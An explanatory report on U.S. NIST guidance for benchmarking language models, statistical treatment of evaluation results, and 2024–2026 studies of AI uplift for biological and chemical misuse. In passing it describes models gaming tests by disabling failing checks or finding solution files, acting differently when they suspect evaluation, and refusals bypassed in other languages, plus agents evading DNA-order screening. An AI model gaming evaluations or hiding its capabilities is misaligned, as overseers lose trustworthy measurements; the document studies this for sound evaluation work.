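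### The 2025 mandate and the AI Action Plan

When Commerce renamed the center in June 2025, it published duties that focused on "demonstrable" risks. That word makes measurement more important, because evaluators have to show that a suspected risk exists. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), Lutnick's instructions were to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards.

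The White House released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, with more than 90 recommended federal actions. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST listed the ones that involve its own work. Those that concern evaluation are to:

- support the science of measuring and evaluating AI models;
- build, maintain and update evaluations related to national security;
- study leading Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and publish the results where appropriate;
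- publish guidelines and resources that help federal agencies run their own evaluations;
- hold meetings at least twice a year to share lessons on building evaluations;
- consider turning a NIST programme on deepfakes into a guideline and a voluntary benchmark for forensic examiners;
- measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks in fields such as healthcare and energy.

Only the second task is specifically about dangerous capabilities. The others serve buyers, economic policy and competition with China, so the center now has to measure how useful models are for ordinary work as well as how dangerous they are. It runs automated tests of software engineering, general reasoning and mathematics alongside its national security work. NIST presented the benchmark draft as its response to the task about federal agencies, which helps explain why so much of the draft applies equally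 to a model that writes code and one that might attack a server.

### Setting an objective and choosing a benchmark

NIST released the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. In an automated benchmark, a model attempts a set of tasks and software, which may itself be a language model, grades the results. The draft's guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at companies that develop or use AI, and at outside evaluators.

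The draft has nine practices in three stages: choosing what to measure, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), which an international network of government evaluators completed in July, builds on the draft and offers outside evaluators more specific advice on several steps. The network still linked to the January draft then.

The center recommends documenting both the intended use of the measurements and the capability behind them, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026). For example, an agency might test whether a model can break into web applications through known flaws. If the agency is buying a tool for its own security staff, it needs to know how the model usually performs. To estimate what a criminal could do, it needs the model's best performance. The draft notes that high-stakes risk assessments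 may focus on best- or worst-case behaviour, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

The agency then has to say exactly what it is measuring, which evaluators call the construct. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman on the center's research blog, warns that claims about a capability often don't match what the benchmark measured. Its example is a claim about mathematical reasoning that rests on accuracy at answering maths problems. The agency could make a similar mistake if its benchmark uses flaws with published exploits. A high score may then partly reflect the model's memory of those exploits, and would be weak evidence of how the model would do on flaws that nobody has written about.

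When choosing a benchmark, the agency should record what each candidate measures and whether that is the capability itself or a proxy for it. NAAIMES also recommends reading the test items where possible and checking their difficulty. A benchmark is "saturated" when the leading models all score so well that it no longer separates them, though their high scores may still be a warning. The agency also needs a baseline, such as the performance of human security testers, to tell whether a score of 10% is strong or weak.

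### Running the benchmark

The evaluator next writes a protocol covering the tasks, prompts, model settings and grading. The draft lists four principles for designing it: comparability, external validity (whether results hold outside the test), cost control and performance optimisation (the draft's term for elicitation).

Making results comparable across models can conflict with eliciting each model's best performance. A prompt given to every model may suit one and confuse another, so the comparison may be less fair than it looks. NAAIMES sensibly recommends that evaluators always grade outputs the same way, but lets them adapt prompts and settings to each model when they want its best performance.

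An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports the best score will overstate what the model can do, because some prompts do well by luck. NAAIMES therefore recommends using separate sets of tasks: a handful for exploration, 70–80% of the benchmark for tuning the prompts, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of tasks usually matters more. This is important for cyber benchmarks, which may have only a few dozen tasks. If the agency's benchmark has 40, the final score could come from about ten.

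Whether to give the model internet access during a test matters especially, according to Smith's summary of the draft, because the model may look up the answers. The agency could disconnect the model, but a real attacker could look up the same exploit online. The agency could also run the test both ways and report the scores separately.

NAAIMES also lists other shortcuts that models find, such as disabling a test their code has failed or finding a solution file left in the test environment. It recommends reading the transcripts of the model's attempts, and using software to scan them when there are too many to read. Transcripts can also show that a score is too low because the model refused, misunderstood the instructions or put a correct answer in the wrong format. A score may also be too low because the company hosting the model compressed it to save money, which can weaken it. A score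 of zero might come from a software bug, so NAAIMES recommends starting with small runs and comparing their results with published scores.

Another problem, which has no good solution yet, is that some models behave differently when something in the task suggests that it is a test. Evaluators can report any transcript in which a model mentions that it might be in a test, but a model may notice this without mentioning it.

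### Three successes in ten runs

For the final stage, the center recommends reporting uncertainty, with confidence intervals or standard errors, and limiting claims to what the test supports. If the agency runs a model ten times independently on one task and it succeeds three times, while its successor succeeds in six of ten runs, the success rate appears to have doubled.

The 95% interval for the first model's success rate is about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes in ten runs would happen only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be just as unlikely. The same method gives about 26% to 88% for the successor.

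| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |

Both models could have a true success rate of 45%. Overlapping intervals don't always rule out a real difference, so it is better to test the difference directly. If the models were equally good and nine of the 20 runs succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time. The runs therefore establish neither that the successor is better nor that the models are equal, and the successor may well be twice as good.

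More runs would help. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the agency would need about 42 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Repeating a short question 42 times is quick, but a long cyber task might take a model hours per run, so the agency would have to decide how much certainty is worth the extra time.

### Claims that a capability is absent

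A model that fails all 30 of its runs could still have a true success rate of nearly 10%, at the 95% confidence level. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 9.5%. When every run fails, the upper limit on the true rate is roughly three divided by the number of runs, so the agency would need about 300 failures to bring the limit down to 1%.

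A 10% success rate can be dangerous if attempts are easy to repeat. Someone who makes 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 88% of the time. This matters for computer break-ins because an attacker can often see whether an attempt worked and try again. It matters less for a laboratory procedure that takes weeks, where the person may not know which step went wrong.

The calculation also accounts only for chance differences between runs. A better prompt, an extra tool or a larger computing budget could turn failures into successes. After 30 failures, a company could accurately report that its model failed every run of a named task under stated conditions, and that the result is consistent with a success rate of up to about 10%, but it should not announce that the model "cannot" exploit web applications.

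One genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but failures, however many, cannot rule out a later success. The center's focus on demonstrable risks therefore needs care, because a small test can fail to demonstrate a risk that is not negligible.

### Accuracy on these questions and on similar ones

Benchmarks usually have many questions, so their scores have two sources of uncertainty. The model may answer the same question differently on another run, and the evaluator might have chosen different questions. NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separates these two sources. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of 19 February 2026, defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on the fixed set of questions and *generalized accuracy* as performance across the wider population of similar questions.

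Two hypothetical models take a benchmark of 100 questions. Model A always gets the same 50 right and the other 50 wrong. Model B has a 50% chance of getting each question right. Both would score about 50% in a single run.

Many evaluators treat a model's score as a simple average and calculate its uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. Here that gives a standard error of 0.5/√100, or five percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 40% to 60% for both models.

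This interval is much too wide for Model A's benchmark accuracy, since the model will score exactly 50% every time. But it is about right for generalized accuracy, because another 100 questions of the same kind might include 43 that Model A can answer, or 58. Rerunning the original questions would not narrow that range, but it would help with Model B, whose uncertainty comes entirely from random variation in its answers to each question. Ten runs of every question would reduce Model B's standard error to about 1.6 points for either kind of accuracy.

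With *n* questions and *k* runs of each, the variance of the average score is:

- *W*/(*nk*) for benchmark accuracy;
- *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*) for generalized accuracy.

*W* is the average variance between runs of the same question, and *B* is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success. Running each question more times reduces only the terms with *k* in them, so once those are small, the evaluator needs more questions. The formula for generalized accuracy also assumes that the questions are a fair sample of the wider population. Benchmark writers seldom choose questions at random, so this assumption deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets.

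NIST compared three methods using results from 22 leading language models on three public benchmarks. The first was the simple average. The second was a "regression-free" method, which uses the average score on each question and accounts for repeated runs. The third was a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a type of statistical model common in other fields but not among AI evaluators.

A simple GLMM gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and treats the difficulties as draws from a wider distribution. The chance *p* of a correct answer follows from log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has about a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. After fitting the abilities and difficulties to the results, the evaluator can estimate how each AI model would do on further questions from the same distribution.

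On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the methods gave similar accuracy estimates but different intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average produced much wider intervals than the regression-free method. For generalized accuracy, the simple average was valid but the least precise, and the GLMM was the most precise. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In such a case, a company could truthfully say its model beat a rival on those questions without having shown that it would do so on a new set.

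The GLMM's extra precision depends on extra assumptions. Evaluators can check some of these against the data, and the model's difficulty estimates may help them find bad questions. On GPQA-Diamond, question-writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for AI models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for AI models, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. Danger tests built from tasks that experts consider hard could have the same problem.

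The statistical model also separates inconsistency on a single question from differences between questions. NIST found that a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent on individual questions in the table task than in the logic task, but their performance varied more between questions.

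An average success rate can hide differences that matter for misuse. If a model breaks into the same four of 40 web applications every time, its average is 10%, but an attacker targeting one of those four will succeed on the first try. A model with a 10% chance against each of the 40 has the same average, but an attacker can keep trying it against any of them. To tell these models apart, an evaluator needs results from several runs of each task.

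Princeton University researchers made a related argument from the point of view of companies that deploy AI agents. They tested 14 leading models, running each task five times, and found that reliability had improved only marginally while accuracy rose steadily. They asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft had treated the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Their case is strong for agents that act without supervision, but an attacker may accept an unreliable model, so a low reliability score does not show that the risk of misuse is low.

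### What government evaluators agreed on

The center founded the international network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members came from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator.

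In February 2026, the network published eight areas of consensus, which appear in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute. Its members agreed that evaluators should:

- set clear objectives before they test;
- explain their methods so that others can, in principle, repeat the test;
- measure either best-case or expected performance, depending on the objective;
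- check the quality of their work, for instance by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately, including the elicitation;
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists;
- report uncertainty and design tests that reflect real use;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Few evaluators would object to any of this, and NIST acknowledged that it overlaps heavily with the center's draft. The point about languages is the most useful addition for safeguard testing, because a model that refuses a request in English may comply in another language.

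The network left five harder questions open. Its members had not settled whether every evaluation needs a risk model, a theory of how the measured capability could lead to harm. The center's misuse draft depends on such reasoning, in the form of threat profiles, but a test on a public benchmark may have nothing to do with risk. The members also had not settled what evaluators should do first when money is short, how much they should publish, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test whole systems.

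AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes answers that some members proposed in July. France's institute recommended first identifying the decision a test will inform and which results would change it. Evaluators could then run light tests, followed by more thorough ones if they find a signal. Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible, but would withhold dangerous biological or cyber data and details of how to defeat safeguards. This protects the public and the test questions, but prevents outsiders from checking some of the most important results. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems.

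### NIST's platform with unpublished questions

On 27 July 2026, NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform that tests models on data their developers can't see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the platform will start with vision language models, which process images and text. The first three subjects are quantum science, genomics and video tasks for public safety. NIST plans to add other subjects and types of AI.

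Keeping the questions secret mainly serves to prevent contamination, since a developer can't train its model on questions it doesn't have. NIST also supplies common data, metrics and scoring, which makes results easier to compare.

Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from looking for wrong answers or badly worded questions, so they have to rely on NIST's own checks. If a developer runs the model on its own computers during a test, the questions could still end up in its records unless the terms of the test prevent this. Keeping the questions secret also doesn't ensure that a test measures the right skill or that the evaluators have brought out the model's best performance.

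AITE's first subjects are not a test of dangerous capabilities. Genomics is relevant to biosecurity, but a good genomics score would not by itself show that a model could help someone make a pathogen.

### What benchmark guidance leaves out

The center acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective. In its draft, it describes them as best suited to structured tasks with answers that software can verify, and less suited to tasks that are subjective, change over time or involve people. It expects to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

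NAAIMES does not cover several kinds of test, including red-teaming of safeguards, expert assessment and human uplift studies. It also leaves problems specific to testing agents to other documents, including NIST's draft, which covers agents in some detail.

An automated benchmark can't measure uplift, because no person takes part in it. Keller and colleagues list the measurement of uplift in realistic biological laboratory work among the center's open questions. Success rates in such studies carry the same statistical uncertainty as those in automated tests, but each run requires a person. If three of ten novices succeed without a model and six of ten succeed with one, the intervals around these rates are as wide as they would be for ten automated runs in each condition. Recruiting another 64 people is much harder than running an automated test another 64 times.

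Expert red-teamers learn from each failure, so their attempts are not independent, and a confidence interval that assumes independent runs does not apply to their results. The center's fullest guidance on recording such exercises is still in its January 2025 draft on misuse.

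## Tests of biological and chemical capability, 2024 to 2026

Appendix D of the January 2025 misuse draft is probably Commerce's most detailed public advice on testing AI models for help with chemical and biological weapons. Like the rest of NIST AI 800-1, it is voluntary and unfinished. Researchers have since tried most of the kinds of tests it describes, and their results seem to conflict. Models now outscore most virologists on written questions about failed experiments. But in a real laboratory in 2025, novices with AI models completed the main tasks no more often than novices with only the internet.

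### Attackers, scenarios and barriers

The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests drawing up threat profiles with specialists in both the science and security. States often have teams of scientists and their own facilities, so the center treats them separately. For other attackers it offers three illustrative profiles:

- an organised violent group with several members, some funding and possible access to a laboratory;
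- an individual with advanced training, such as a PhD in a relevant field;
- a lone actor or small group with little expertise and few resources.

For each profile, the developer can assess the attacker's scientific skill, time, access to materials and ability to use AI, including getting around safeguards. A model that explains basic technique might help the lone actor a lot and the PhD hardly at all. Uplift trials have mostly recruited novices, so they provide little evidence about trained scientists.

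The appendix describes three broad scenarios, in which an attacker releases a known agent that could start an epidemic, releases a chemical or non-contagious agent in a crowded place, or designs an enhanced or entirely new agent. The developer then considers which barriers the model could lower. Technical barriers include a lack of hands-on skill and an inability to work out why an experiment failed. Operational barriers include a lack of equipment or money, and suppliers' checks on their customers. Motivational barriers include the belief that the project is too difficult to attempt.

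Most tests concern the technical barriers, so they don't cover the possibility that a model gives poor advice but makes an attacker confident enough to start. The center suggests that trials also record changes in participants' confidence and motivation, which would partly fill this gap.

No developer can test every scenario, so the center recommends choosing a representative set and comparing the scenarios by how severe the harm would be, how much the model would likely help an attacker overcome the barriers, and how much that help would add to what the attacker could already do. It wants companies to work closely with government agencies on this, because companies know their models and agencies know more about attackers.

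### Kinds of test and safe substitutes

The center describes four common kinds of test:

- automated benchmarks, which usually have hundreds or thousands of questions;
- assistant tasks, in which the model gives guidance on a specific job and graders score it against a rubric;
- expert assessment, in which specialists question the model and judge how useful its answers would be;
- uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who don't.

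According to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, uplift studies generally give more reliable evidence about real-world capability than expert assessment. In some studies, participants do only computer work, while in others they plan an entire project on paper, from the idea to the release. In the most expensive studies, they work in a laboratory.

The center advises that uplift studies use a sample large enough to rule out a worrying effect. Participants should resemble the attacker in the threat profile, and organisers should test their skills beforehand because people misjudge their own. Laboratory participants need time for several attempts, since they usually improve after early failures. The analysis should look closely at anyone who does exceptionally well, because a model that greatly helps one person in 50 could be dangerous even if the average result barely changes.

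Models should have the tools that experts use, such as literature search and bioinformatics software. In joint US and UK pilot tests, models did better on DNA and protein tasks when they could run code.

The center recommends having participants complete proxy tasks or single steps in making a dangerous agent, rather than the whole process, and suggests that specialists check whether these require comparable skill. Very easy tasks have become less useful because leading models often match experts on them, so scores on these tasks can no longer provide reassurance.

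A company without a laboratory can compare its model with one that others have already studied. Suppose laboratory trials found that model A helped people substantially. If model B does much worse on laboratory troubleshooting questions, its developer might conclude that B's risk is manageable. Without A's laboratory results, the developer would learn which model scores higher but not how much either one helps.

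Publishing results can also be dangerous. The center suggests that developers publish the general method, the types of attacker and how experts were selected, but consider carefully whether to share detailed scenarios, new routes to harm or information about particular pathogens. When test results conflict, it advises developers to err on the side of caution.

### The Johns Hopkins comments

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a research group on biosecurity, commented on both drafts. In September 2024 it made four requests in Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The second draft met them only in part:

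| Request on the first draft | Result in the second draft |
|---|---|
| Apply the guideline explicitly to large biological AI models | Not met; Appendix D is about general-purpose models |
| Give biological models their own section, or mark which advice suits them | Mostly not met; the center notes that they need other kinds of measurement |
| Put pandemic-level risks first | Partly met; the appendix stresses contagious agents but sets no fixed order |
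| Cover accidents, or limit the title and text to deliberate misuse and write separate guidance | Mostly not met; one sentence in the appendix suggests considering unintentional harm |

The most important disagreement is over biological models, which work with biological data such as protein sequences. Some can design new proteins. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argued that the largest of these models now met the 2023 order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Its main example was ESM3, whose largest version has 98 billion parameters and was trained on data from 2.78 billion proteins.

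ESM3 clearly meets the size criterion, but the evidence that it is dangerous was weaker. Johns Hopkins pointed out that the developers had removed viral sequences from the training data of the open version, which suggests that they saw some risk. But it acknowledged that no public study had measured how much such models increase the risk of misuse.

Such a study would be difficult to run. A red team testing a chatbot can check whether it passes on dangerous knowledge that experts already have, but a design model might produce new knowledge. An expert often can't tell from a protein's sequence whether the protein would be harmful, and finding out could require a dangerous laboratory experiment. Johns Hopkins therefore recommended testing whether such a model can design something harmless, with secure handling of the results.

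In the group's March 2025 response, Hanke and colleagues welcomed Appendix D but repeated the requests on biological models. They also wanted tests of whether a chatbot could help a non-expert operate these specialised models. Such tests would be a useful addition because general-purpose models might give many more people access to design tools that now require training.

Hanke and colleagues also worried that the guidance could cause dangerous experiments. A developer whose red team reports an alarming answer may feel pressure to find out whether it works. The appendix says organisations "typically find it valuable" to use safe substitutes when the task involves making dangerous agents. Hanke and colleagues wanted the center to recommend outright that developers not try to make the real agents. They were right, because "typically" lets a developer decide that its own case is unusual.

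### Written planning exercises

Early studies of uplift mostly took place on paper. One came from Mouton, Lucas and Guest at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, in 2024. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues list it among the public studies that concentrated on planning and finding information in text. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

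The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that controlled studies found limited evidence that general-purpose models substantially increased people's threat-related capability beyond what they could do with internet access. This finding was useful for assessing the models of the time but is of little use for assessing today's.

Planning exercises are safe and fairly cheap, and they can cover parts of a project that no laboratory trial could include. Their weakness is that experts judge whether a plan looks workable, but nobody carries it out. A plan can therefore score well and still fail at the first practical difficulty, and a person with a mediocre plan may improve it after seeing what goes wrong.

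### Expert question sets

By 2025, attention had moved to difficult question sets written by experts. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments, a skill that people usually learn in the lab and can't get from a textbook alone.

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives these average scores:

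| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| About three dozen leading experts, each answering a portion | 22% |
| Novices with AI models | 28% |
| The latest AI models alone | 55–61% |

In an account published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors noted that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities. These results persuaded many people that models had practical as well as textbook knowledge.

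The novices, who had help from models, scored about half as high as models of the same kind did alone. Some of the models' ability was evidently lost when novices used them, perhaps because the novices asked the wrong questions or could not recognise a good answer.

The novices' results came from a study by Scale Labs, Scale AI's research division, with SecureBio and academic partners. Novices with AI models consistently did better than a group with only internet search and beat trained experts on several benchmarks. Across eight sets of computer-based tasks, the assisted novices were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet group, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

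Scale's study measured uplift but did not test whether anyone could carry out the work. High scores on question sets are good evidence that a model has relevant knowledge, but weaker evidence that a particular user could use that knowledge to cause harm.

Question sets also become less useful over time. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how well each question separates stronger models from weaker ones, and found that many tasks no longer separated them. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which experts think are more relevant to real risks, so an average over a whole benchmark can hide improvement on those tasks.

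### The laboratory trial of 2025

The largest public trial in a physical laboratory ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site, a nonprofit research group, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have access to only the internet. He used NIST's public source of random numbers, so outsiders could check the assignment.

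Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each. They worked alone on five tasks:

1. measuring liquids accurately with a pipette;
2. growing human cells;
3. assembling pieces of DNA, known as molecular cloning;
4. producing a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy;
5. measuring RNA.

Together the tasks resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff gave participants goals and safety training but no instructions for the experiments. Participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

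The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests) switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group produced them.

That main measure was completion of cell culture, cloning and virus production. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference:

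| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The ratio of the two completion rates for the core tasks was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the result is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

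The clearest hint of a benefit was in cell culture, where participants with AI succeeded about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. The result was statistically significant at the usual threshold among participants who attended regularly, but that analysis excludes people who dropped out and was one of several comparisons. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which check only for an improvement and so make it easier for one to reach significance.

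The AI group also got further through the experiments. A larger share of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This could matter for misuse, since someone who gets close to finishing may succeed with more time.

Because so few people completed the core tasks, the researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, a range that includes 1, meaning no effect. The estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. This analysis used more of the data than the main comparison, but the researchers had not planned it before the trial, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis to test in another trial.

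The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect at such low success rates. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about 36% of the time. The null result is still good evidence against a very large effect.

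### How both results can be true

A model can outscore most virologists on a written test and still fail to get a novice through an experiment, because the test leaves out most of what the novice has to do. An expert has already identified the problem in each test question and described it precisely. A novice in the laboratory has to notice that the cells look wrong, describe them, judge the model's reply and act on it with little manual skill.

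Some of this knowledge is easier to show than to write down. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph may be the best way for a beginner to describe a problem.

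The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but in the cloning task they often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the transcripts and found that models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Participants therefore faced obstacles besides missing hand skills, and more accurate models might remove some of them.

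Such errors compound over long projects. If a model correctly answers 60% of hard troubleshooting questions, a novice relying on it to solve five unrelated problems in a row, with one attempt at each, has about an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of solving all five. Real novices can try again, as they could in the trial, which would improve their chances if they could tell which answer was wrong.

Hong and colleagues found that neither the amount of text participants exchanged with the models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success in cell culture. Encouraging participants to use the models more might not have changed the result, though better training might have.

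### Why the trial does not cover newer models

For most of the trial, the AI group used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available to them with about two weeks left. The trial can't show how much later models would help the same people, and its authors warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. Many novices also now have much more practice with AI than the participants had in the summer of 2025.

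Automation may be a bigger change. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which can use software and work through several steps, on three tasks that require both biology and programming. The agents wrote code for laboratory robots, designed DNA fragments for assembly, and tried to get past the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. Every agent tested beat the median human expert on all three tasks.

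Liu and colleagues then tested some of the code in a laboratory, where a robot running scripts by OpenAI's o4-mini-high correctly assembled DNA in three experiments. The novices in Active Site's trial also had access to o4-mini, but few completed the core tasks. The tasks were different, and assembling DNA is not the same as producing a virus. Still, the comparison suggests that a robot may be able to use a model's knowledge where a beginner can't, a risk that a trial of novices doing lab work by hand would miss.

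Newer models should also be tested, because developers are trying to fix the kinds of errors that held people back in 2025. A good new trial would use more participants or somewhat easier tasks, so that enough people succeed for any difference between groups to show. It might also have one group work with laboratory automation. Such a trial would take months, and the models might change again in that time. The center's suggestion to use laboratory results to design cheaper benchmarks is probably the best way to keep up between trials, as long as someone keeps checking the benchmarks against new laboratory results.

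### DualChem and questions with two uses

Chemistry has had fewer public tests than biology. On 28 October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the center. The two had announced a cooperative research agreement in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the subject.

DualChem has 600 questions on topics including molecular design and how to make substances. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions could come from either a legitimate chemist or someone planning harm, whereas earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests. One example is a question about a general process for making proteins, which can serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

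Scale tested about 30 leading models and gave the results to FedScoop, which reported them in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models answered about 50% of the dual-use questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. They often rated the seriousness of a question differently from the experts. They usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use.

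Answering is not always a mistake, because a model that refused every question with a possible harmful use would be nearly useless to chemists. A more worrying result is that the models did not refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, or answer more often in the opposite case, as Scale's researchers had expected.

DualChem therefore tests both capability and safeguards, and the two results are best read separately. When a model that should have refused gives a wrong answer, the failure to refuse may be harmless for now, but it becomes more serious when the next version gets the answer right. That improvement could come quickly. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* reports that the company's scores on 99 problems about developing medicines rose from 58.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 84.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Those are ordinary research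 tasks, so the scores don't measure misuse, but they suggest that DualChem's accuracy figures will soon be out of date.

Scale describes the benchmark as a way to study how much a model helps a novice. The published results include no comparison of people with and without a model, so they don't measure uplift in the usual sense. FedScoop's account also gives no score for human chemists, so it is hard to judge whether 67% is high. Scale keeps the questions private, so outsiders can't check their quality, which is also true of NIST's AITE platform.

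### From test results to a release decision

A developer needs to decide which test results would change its release plans. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends naming the harmful outcome and the threshold, the attacker and their existing means, and the obstacle that the model removes. The evaluator then looks for a change in speed, scale, reliability, secrecy or the expertise required. One such threshold might be "the model enables a novice to complete a step that novices with the internet almost never complete". A threshold such as "the model scores above 60% on virology questions" is much easier to test, but someone still has to explain why 60% is the dangerous level.

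The developer also has to decide whether uncertain results call for precautions. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. According to Hindustan Times, results like those on the virology test influenced such decisions. The companies did not need proof that a novice had succeeded. By that standard, Active Site's trial would not have justified removing the precautions, because it did not rule out a moderate benefit.

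Forecasters in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. An effect that large is well outside the intervals for the mid-2025 models. The forecast is also a judgement about a hypothetical result, and forecasts of the 2025 trial itself were too high. Before learning the outcome, experts and skilled forecasters expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and the actual figure was about a fifth of that.

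Before releasing its Beam model, the developer Reflection ran a small trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus that could serve as a weapon. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, compares the help they got from Beam with the help from Kimi K3, an existing model. Graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and the trial covered only one pathogen.

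Reflection noted that the sample was small and had a significant outlier, but concluded that neither model offers "material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The evidence as described does not support a conclusion this firm, because a small sample with an outlier can easily miss a real difference. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 also tests only whether Beam adds to the risk from existing models. Reflection would need a separate comparison to show how much either model helps beyond what the internet offers. If the outlier was a participant who did exceptionally well, the center would advise studying that person's work closely.

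Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. It was open about the limits of its written trial, and a company with a modest budget could reasonably start with a written trial. It would have been safer to conclude that the trial found no clear difference between the models and left the size of any uplift uncertain. The decision to release Beam would then have depended on its other tests, its safeguards and how much uncertainty the company was willing to accept.

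When tests do suggest a risk, withholding the model is only one option. The U.S. AI Safety Institute sorts capabilities by how much legitimate use they have and suggests matching access to each group:

| Capability | Examples | Suggested access |
|---|---|---|
| Many legitimate uses, some potential for misuse | Reviewing literature; planning experiments | Basic identity checks and monitoring |
| Important legitimate uses, serious potential for harm | Laboratory troubleshooting; automating experiments | Proof of institutional affiliation and closer monitoring as well |
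| Very few legitimate uses | Turning an agent into a weapon; evading biosecurity checks | Highly restricted access and continuous monitoring |

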